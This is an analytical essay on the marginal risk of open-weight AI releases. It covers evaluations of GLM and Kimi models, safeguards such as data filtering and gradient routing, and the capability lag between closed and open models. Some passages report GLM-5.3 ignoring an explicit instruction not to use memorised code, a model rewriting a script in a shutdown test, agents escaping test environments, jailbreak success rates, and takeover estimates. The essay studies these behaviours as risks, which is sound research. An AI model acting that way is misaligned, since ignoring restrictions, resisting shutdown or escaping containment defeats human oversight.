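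### SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both areas. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a broadly similar view of GLM-5.2's hacking ability in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

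Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A slightly weaker model that helps with everything can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. This supports using what attackers can actually obtain as the baseline, but the tests do not measure how much more harm attackers would do with such a model. Since Opus 4.7 never completed the hacking test, SaferAI's comparison of the two models' hacking ability must rest on incomplete results.

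The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, got a more mixed result. It found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attack code and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting prompts designed to get around its safeguards and attempts to hijack it while it worked as an agent. The two evaluators probably differ on biology because they asked different questions, since a model can refuse an openly dangerous request and still help with one that could come from an ordinary laboratory.

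CAISI adds that anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. A refusal rate is therefore a better guide to what careless or unskilled users can get from the model than to what determined users can. The rate also matters for people who use the model through a hosting company, which can keep the safeguards and add its own.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

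On 29 September 2026, about a month after Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple methods of getting around its safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release had significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to criminals, but acknowledged that defenders could use them too.

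The finding about attack-building matters more for marginal risk. Z.AI had held back the weights for two weeks, partly to strengthen the safeguards, but even perfect safeguards would not have lasted after the release. Weak safeguards do make the model easier for an unskilled person to misuse on the first day, but the large contrast with Claude mostly reflects the difference between a closed service and a downloadable file. The contrast would be much the same for almost any open-weight model once someone had altered it.

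Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its assessment needs support from others. Fasano and colleagues note that on 17 September CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The Japanese institute's result also supports the assessment.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular also tested the version that Z.AI had published. Irregular gave the model 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which an attacker has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 refused none of them, but it completed only three at least once and never completed the other ten. In the three it completed, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines,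 and repaired its own scripts. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model.

Irregular's other tests show why scores can mislead. Its researchers planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Their review of the transcripts suggested that the model had used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by spotting what has changed, which would not help with unfamiliar software. In some runs the memory only confirmed what the model had already found, so the score reflected both skill at finding flaws and memory of the code. Irregular had seen the same reliance on memory in closed models.

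### Nathan Lambert's reply

Lambert answered Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco, Lambert's main point was that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

The lack of publicly attributed attacks is only weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is not seriously useful to attackers. A criminal who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.AI, and a victim may never learn which tools the attacker used. Investigations also take time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is seriously useful to attackers, and that a seriously useful model has a 20% chance of leading to a publicly attributed attack within six weeks, compared with 2% for any other model. Six weeks without such an attack should then lower the 50% estimate only to about 45%.

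Lambert's point is stronger against anyone who predicted an immediate wave of attacks, because high test scores do not lead directly to attacks. In two security evaluations cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at cybersecurity investigation and finding flaws. Criminals would still have to turn such abilities into a working operation, choose targets and collect the money without getting caught. None of the tests of GLM-5.3 measured how much the model helps with those steps.

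### From test scores to real harm

The best-documented harm from open weights has come from image generators, which are much smaller than frontier language models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The marginal risk is clear in this case because closed services can block such requests, and an offender needs little skill or equipment to run an altered model at home.

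Evidence is much weaker for catastrophic harms, partly because most attackers face obstacles that a model cannot remove, such as getting materials and laboratory space for a biological weapon. Researchers can measure some of a model's effect directly in an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with the model and how well a second group does it with only ordinary tools. This design fits the definition of marginal risk better than a benchmark does, because the second group supplies the baseline. But the task has to be a safe substitute for the real one, and the volunteers may be less persistent than a terrorist. The published results on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from tests of models, not from uplift trials.

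A good safety record cannot settle the question either. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe were 2.6%, the chance of three years without one would be about 92%. If the risk were 1%, the chance would be about 97%. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no help in telling which rate is right, although someone who cares about the far future has good reason to care about the difference. Frequent harms such as fraud are different, because a change in the number of cases would start to show within months if investigators could trace which tools criminals used.

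Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened.

### Which safeguards outlast a release

A developer can reduce the marginal risk of a release by building in protections that still work after the model is downloaded, but few of the usual protections do.

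| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filters, identity checks and monitoring | Users can run the model without them |
| Trained refusals | Users can remove them and share the altered model |
| Training that makes a model resist tampering | It takes more effort to overcome, but determined users can still do so |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | The model still lacks the knowledge, but users can supply it |
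| Removing a module that holds a dangerous ability | The ability may stay missing, though researchers have shown this only at small scale |

Casper and colleagues report that people had already shared thousands of open-weight language models with their safeguards deliberately disabled. They think enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder. A recent preprint cited in *Media Monitor* likewise found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering.

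Tamper resistance helps less than it seems to, because once one group alters a model and shares it, everyone can download it. It therefore has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share an altered model. It may still delay this, and it helps most when the people able to overcome it would rather not share the result.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records may therefore make it less safe without knowing, and should test it again before patients use it.

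### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from ever learning the most dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during the first and longest stage of training, on trillions of words of text, and Casper and colleagues note that it is hard to remove knowledge afterwards. Refusal training only makes a model less likely to use what it has learned. If the material was filtered out beforehand, anyone who downloads the model and wants it to have that knowledge has to add it.

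Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* in 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by methods applied after training, and they did no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

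This is the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard can survive a release. The researchers attacked their own models and compared filtering with other defences on the same kind of model. But Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models they tested. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need much more thorough filtering. A large model might learn a good deal from a few missed documents, even if a small one would learn nothing from them.

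Other developers have had mixed results with filtering. It did not work well in gpt-oss, and it is hard to tell why because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it. Casper and colleagues conclude from the available studies that filtering lasts best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well on narrow scientific topics, and on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

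Removing a whole field from the training data has drawbacks. The method in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents, and a model that knows little about viruses will be less useful to people who develop vaccines. A developer may also find a mistake in the filter only after a long training run and have to start again. Removing hacking knowledge is more of a problem, because a defender who repairs a flaw and a criminal who exploits it need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. Moonshot says it reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may provide some evidence once outsiders have tested the model thoroughly.

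Filtering also fails when users supply the missing information. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models could still use dangerous material that the researchers gave them, as a search tool might. An attacker who already has a technical manual can ask the model to explain it. Filtering therefore protects less against experts who can find such material than against people who would not know what to look for. It may also protect less over time, because models that reason better might work out some of what they were never taught. Casper and colleagues cite early research in which language models inferred general facts from information scattered across their training data.

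Unlike refusals, filtering still forces an attacker to find the right material, recognise it and give it to the model, and each step can go wrong. Filtering also leaves room for other defences, such as restricting access to the most dangerous papers, which would be pointless if every downloaded model had memorised them.

### Building the ability into a removable part

Filtering training data forces a developer to choose between a model that knows virology and one that does not. Modular training is meant to produce both models from a single training run. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues described one way to do this, called gradient routing.

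In ordinary training, every example slightly adjusts weights throughout the model, so knowledge of a subject spreads across it. With gradient routing, the developer labels the examples about a dangerous subject and lets them adjust only a reserved part of the model, while other examples train the rest. After training, the developer can delete the reserved part and publish what remains, while approved researchers use the complete model on the developer's servers.

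This could also reduce the damage from imperfect labels. In ordinary filtering, the model learns from any dangerous document the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues found signs that once a reserved part of the model begins to specialise in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled examples on that subject. Deleting that part would then remove this knowledge too.

The research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei cited in July has the same aim, but nobody has yet shown that this separation works in a large model. A frontier model may use the same knowledge for many tasks, so deleting the part that helps with attacks could also damage ordinary programming. Modular training would share the main limit of filtering, which is that users could still supply the missing information. The developer would also have to keep the deleted part secure, because a thief who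 posted it online could undo the protection.

Even if removing abilities from a model before release worked, the developer would keep exclusive use of the most powerful ones. That is the purpose when the ability is designing a virus. But people who want open weights as a check on concentrated power would object if developers also removed other abilities, such as advanced AI research, and called that a safety measure.

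### Whether a release makes loss of control more likely

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they lacked evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Amodei wants developers to test for it before release. They may disagree less than it appears, since a danger can be serious enough to test for even if open weights do not increase it.

AI agents running on both closed and open-weight models escaped from test environments in 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) refers to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, involving their own closed models, and to another that independent researchers reported, involving the open-weight Kimi K3. These incidents do not show whether publishing a model's weights makes escapes more frequent or more harmful, because nobody has compared the same model with and without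 its weights published.

There are good reasons to expect one more release to add some risk. Many more people run a published model, and some of them will give it access to important systems without supervising it. The developer also cannot correct a fault in every copy. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering and that it sometimes encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned all its users to the earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. It could not have done that with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues themselves describe how a flaw in one open-weight model, such as an ability to deceive monitoring, can spread to the many products built on it. They classify this as a risk of accidents, but if that ability became widespread, it would also make AI systems harder to control.

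Publishing the weights also removes an obstacle to a system's spread. Someone, or the system itself, would have to copy a closed model's weights from protected servers before the model could run beyond its developer's reach. An agent built on an open-weight model would need only enough computing power, because the weights are already public. Computing power is still a serious obstacle for the largest models, since a system that needs dozens of specialised chips is hard to hide and expensive to keep running, but it is a smaller obstacle for a model that runs on two desktop computers.

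One more release might also reduce long-run risk, or add little to it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and such research might prevent a later failure in a more powerful system. The most capable models are closed. If loss of control requires abilities that only those models have, publishing a weaker one adds little danger, at least until open models reach the same level.

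Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when explicitly told not to, and used the code to reach correct answers. This is much less serious than escaping human control, but a company that gives an agent access to its systems relies on the agent to respect restrictions. Irregular advises testing whether it does before granting wider access.

Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model comes closest to measuring the added risk. Its results with and without the provider's safeguards differed by 28 percentage points, which is an estimate of what release changes for that one behaviour. The estimate comes from one model in an artificial situation, where rewriting a script harms nobody. Repeating the comparison on other models, with tasks closer to real work, would show whether Tse and colleagues were right to leave the risk out.

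## Whether defenders get enough time

Closed models usually reach a new level of hacking ability some months before open-weight models. During this capability lag, software companies can use a closed model to find and repair their own flaws, while the model's developer can still refuse to serve criminals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore treats the lag as preparation time. Whether the lag is long enough depends on how long defence takes, which varies far more between fields than the lag does.

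### The lag in hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 suited someone like a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 called for at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the best models four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

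The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. Stalls are also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may just be bad at keeping a long job going.

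Together, the tests showed a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so defenders had less time than before.

Open models are also cheaper for attackers to run. One full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. V4-Pro didn't get as far as a mid-range Anthropic model released seven months before it.

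CAISI, the American government's testing body, reached a similar figure by a different method, which combines each model's results from many tests into a single score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6, which is four months older, in hacking ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older, in overall ability.

Later that July, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found it much more reliable in long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had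 solved none of the same challenges. But the joint assessment was limited because the institutes based their overall rating of Kimi K3's hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 flaws, all in the same component of the Chrome browser.

The newest figure, from December, is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Moonshot had said that it cut the hacking data in this model's training, but that evidently did not keep the model below Mythos 5's level.

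Even if the lag stays the same, the danger grows, because defenders still have about five months to prepare but the attacks become more capable each time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the lag holds, people will be able to download a model with that ability in the first half of 2027.

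### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer on Epoch's separate index for hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

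Mozilla estimated the general lag from data on how long a task a model can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. This length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, and Mozilla's estimate of the lag is 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore manage tasks longer than open models can by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open one can do about a 7-hour task. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with the length of task they can do doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but AISI's December result shows no sign that they are catching up in hacking.

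| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, July | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Average of the leading models | 4 |
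| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 |

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than in overall ability, while Epoch AI found the reverse. They tested different models, but much of the disagreement probably comes from their choice of benchmarks.

An easy test hides differences between good models because they all score near the top. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%, which would suggest almost no lag. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models build attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Epoch AI found that easy tests had also misled people who compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Several early tests were too easy to show that Mythos Preview was much better at building attacks, and some people had tested an earlier, weaker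 version of it.

Public tests can also overstate a model's ability if their questions were in its training data, a problem that private tests avoid by withholding the questions from developers. GLM-5.2 came within 15 percentage points of Mythos Preview on a well-known public test of repairing software, but was 38 points behind on a private CAISI test of translating programs into other programming languages. The tests measure different skills, so training on public questions may explain only part of the difference between the two gaps.

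The lag also depends on the test. GLM-5.3 led every other model on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, but was well behind on ExploitBench. A researcher who used only CyberGym would find no lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did worse in hacking than in general tests. This is plausible because closed developers block many hacking requests, and a model cannot learn from answers that its developer never obtained. However, nobody has shown that distillation is the cause.

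The lag also depends on the standard of success. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, which is a short lag if a single success is the standard. But by then the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 in only one. Someone protecting a single valuable target should worry about the first success, because a patient attacker can keep trying. Reliability matters more for estimating how many targets an attacker could break into at a given cost.

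### Who gets the time

Published estimates of defenders' lead time usually count from the release of the closed model, but most defenders cannot use a restricted model on that day. Anthropic's staff had wide use of Mythos Preview from 24 February, about six months before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. The first 50 or so organisations in Project Glasswing had less than five months. Everyone else got access with the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, under three months before the GLM-5.3 weights, and its safeguards blocked some of the work they wanted to do. The US government also suspended Fable 5 for 18 days of that period.

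The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. It had forecast that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The forecast concerned many developers rather than one, but Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that such models "have now arrived". A company that had planned its repairs around the forecast would have been late.

The release of another closed model shortens defenders' head start much less. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that this advantage was disappearing faster than expected, because GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview had done so in three. That difference is too small to rank the models. Anthropic lost its lead, but OpenAI could still monitor its users and refuse their requests, so attackers gained only to the extent that they could get around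 those safeguards.

### How fast people can repair software

Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. AI has made finding flaws very fast. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.AI reported using GLM-5.3 to find over 2,400 flaws in operating systems, browser engines and network protocols. Neither figure shows how many of these flaws have been fixed.

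Correcting software flaws takes longer than finding them because people have to check each report and make sure the repair breaks nothing else. In late October 2026, companies disclosed so many critical flaws in popular software that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that the specialists who respond to such emergencies were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system is working. That may be right, since disclosed flaws can be repaired, but strained teams also leave a growing queue of unrepaired flaws.

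Installing a patch is usually the slowest step. Suppose half the machines still at risk are patched each month. If the patch is ready three months before attackers get a capable model, one machine in eight will still be exposed when they do, or 125,000 out of a million. Some equipment, such as an old hospital scanner, may never be patched.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Open-source developers usually publish a fix in the code before the new version reaches users, and anyone can read it and work out which flaw it repairs. Security specialists call the time between publication and the update reaching users the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap.

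The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. The model built a web page that could read files from any visitor's computer. The attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model had to combine the newly published flaws with others. For the most recent versions, it also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

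The low price leaves out much of the work. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox experiments, including setting up a realistic test environment. They spent a similar sum on Google Chrome without success. A criminal would also have to bring victims to the page and use what the attack stole. Still, Firefox has about 200 million users and now issues a new version every week. If an attack takes two days to build, the attacker has roughly five days before the next version, and longer against people who update late.

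The capability lag therefore gives defenders time to fix old flaws in software before attackers have a capable model. After that, each published fix starts a race, lasting days, between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and defenders trying to get the fix installed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install and moving them from test versions to final releases faster. Both are feasible for a browser that updates itself, but secrecy is awkward for projects whose volunteers work in public. Secrecy may also protect less in future, because AI is getting better at recovering readable code from finished programs.

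### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web contrasts this with the view of Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who thinks the argument is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, but about different defenders. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, nearly every user is soon protected at no cost. A hospital with a hundred kinds of equipment depends on a hundred suppliers and its own overworked staff to get flaws fixed.

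Events in autumn 2026 fell between the most alarming and the most reassuring forecasts. In early October Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". By the end of the month he mostly stood by this, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how people maintain software. He noted that the chaos had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products and had not brought down public infrastructure. This evidence covers only a few weeks and one level of AI ability, but it suggests that software defenders can cope with a lag of around five months, at some cost, provided they already have capable tools and the money to act on what they find.

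### Biology

Dario Amodei fears that this balance will be far worse in biology, where an attacker with a capable model might need little time and defenders would need years. In his July statement for Anthropic, he gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the testing and production of COVID-19 vaccines, as his example of slow defence. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and US regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

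A few months' warning does little to help defenders against a virus. They cannot fix the human body's weaknesses in advance as they can fix a browser's, and they may not know which virus to prepare for.

One good reply is that attacks take longer than Amodei fears. A model can give advice, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. These barriers already exist and do not depend on keeping model weights private. However, an attacker can turn to the least careful supplier, and Amodei worries about models good enough to help attackers make do with widely available materials.

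Another reply is that AI will also speed up defence. It can help to design vaccines, but design was already quick in 2020. Moderna settled on its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the remaining time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to have a vaccine ready 100 days after a new threat appears. That would be a big improvement, but an unchecked epidemic that doubled every five days would grow about a millionfold in that time.

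The most convincing reply is that many defences work against almost any virus, so people can put them in place beforehand. Stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses would help before a vaccine existed. But fitting out hospitals, schools and offices takes years, so these defences weaken Amodei's conclusion only if governments start well before a dangerous model appears. Those years of preparation would then matter more than the few months added by the lag between closed and open models.

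Nobody has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology as carefully as in hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind the leading closed models in biology. CAISI's biology test recorded how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but didn't check whether the answers were right.

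### Resilience over restriction

Some researchers think that if other developers will match a dangerous model within months, governments should worry less about who has it and more about how well society can withstand its use. Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues made this case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them gets harder as more organisations learn to build them, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore want society to reduce the harm a given ability causes once it has spread.

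They divide the ways of doing this into avoidance, defence and remedy. For ransomware, avoidance makes an attack less likely, for instance by making ransoms harder to collect. Defence makes an attack fail, perhaps because a hospital has updated its software. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, as when the hospital restores its records from a backup. Good backups make a hospital safer whether the attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or none.

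Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), where they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. If they are right, attackers who need to build a complicated operation should be slowed down. But defenders such as hospitals, schools and local governments are among the slowest organisations to change, and Papadatos's ransomware gang is among the fastest.

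Resilience has the advantage of not requiring every developer in the world to agree, but somebody has to pay for it in advance, and the people most exposed are often the least able to. Remedies also do little against the outcomes longtermists fear most, because nobody would be left to restore anything after extinction, and a permanent tyranny would not allow it. Only avoidance and defence help against those outcomes, and both have to work the first time.

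Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction, which is more persuasive than treating the two as rivals. Restriction gives defenders time, which is best used to build resilience. But withholding a model can slow adaptation if it denies small companies, foreign hospitals and independent researchers the tools they need to find their own weaknesses. Some developers are trying to fill this gap with narrower tools. Cisco's open-weight Antares models, for example, search code for flaws, though attackers can use them too.

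### What a delay can buy

A developer that holds back a model for safety needs to know who will use the time and for what. Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, long enough for about two weekly browser updates. If its partners had reported the most serious browser flaws on the first day, many users could have been protected from them before the release. The same delay would have done almost nothing for a hospital whose equipment gets an update once a year.

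The developer could therefore tie the delay to particular fixes. It could give the maintainers of widely used software early access to the model, help them write fixes, and publish the weights after most users had installed the important ones. That might take two months for browsers and cloud services. Waiting until every old machine was fixed would mean never publishing, so the developer would still have to decide how many exposed machines to accept.

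A five-month delay would not give society enough time to prepare for a model that gave serious help with making a pandemic virus. If the developer cannot leave that ability out of the published weights, releasing them after the delay would leave almost everyone as exposed as an immediate release would.

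## How a developer who cares about the far future should decide

In an ordinary assessment, a developer would compare what people gain from a model over the next few years with the harm they might do with it. Longtermists also count all the effects that come later. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a demanding version of this view. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next century or so.

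The argument depends on how many people may live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate gives an expected total of at least 10²⁴ future beings. They also test it with a lower figure, 10¹⁴, based on the assumption that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years. Even with that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

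Since most effects of today's choices fade, Greaves and MacAskill look for "persistent states", conditions that would last an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the obvious one. Another could arise if an authoritarian leader developed superintelligent AI before anyone else and eventually handed power to an AI system with the same goals, which would never die of old age. A developer's choice matters to the far future if it changes the chance that the world enters a worse persistent state instead of a better one.

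### Permanent harm on both sides

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. Releasing model weights could contribute to extinction or collapse, and withholding them could contribute to dystopia.

Suppose, for illustration, that a release would raise the risk of extinction by three in a million and lower the risk of an equally bad permanent tyranny by two in a million. On the lower estimate of future lives, the release would lose 100 million lives on average. If the two numbers were swapped, it would save 100 million. Cheaper software matters little compared with either outcome. But nobody can estimate the two changes in risk well enough to know which is larger, so a developer who accepts longtermism knows which effects matter most but not whether to release the model.

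The comparison also depends on whether a future without people would be worse for anyone. Some philosophers think it would not, because nobody would be there to miss it. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this view weakens their case for preventing extinction, but it does not affect their case for preventing a permanent tyranny, because a great many people would live under one. A developer who holds this view should give lock-in relatively more weight, although extinction would still kill everyone alive at the time.

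*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, puts rough numbers on a similar trade-off for models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. It still concludes that release would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the weights to reduce the risk of an AI takeover and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. The essay puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

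Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so lowering those expected deaths by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of deaths from the release. Nobody has measured whether open weights achieve even that small a reduction. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the most dangerous ones private. The essay acknowledges that release would bring much less benefit if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. It also predicts that open weights will become harmful overall once models can speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help.

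### Effects that nobody can estimate

A common objection to longtermism is that people are clueless about the far future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that for a trivial choice, such as whether to go shopping, the unforeseeable effects plausibly cancel out, because there is no reason to expect them to favour either option. For a weightier choice, such as funding AI safety research, they think it too pessimistic to say the work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

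Neither reply helps much with open weights. A developer has good reasons to expect both lasting benefits and lasting harms from a release, and those reasons are too different in kind to assume they cancel out. Safety research at least has one intended effect on the far future, whereas a release helps researchers, attackers, competitors and governments all at once.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider people who use a range of probabilities because they find any single figure arbitrary. On this approach, one option is clearly better only if it is better on every reasonable estimate. Many decisions to release or withhold a model would fail that test. Greaves and MacAskill don't think such doubts defeat their general argument, but they list cluelessness among its weakest points.

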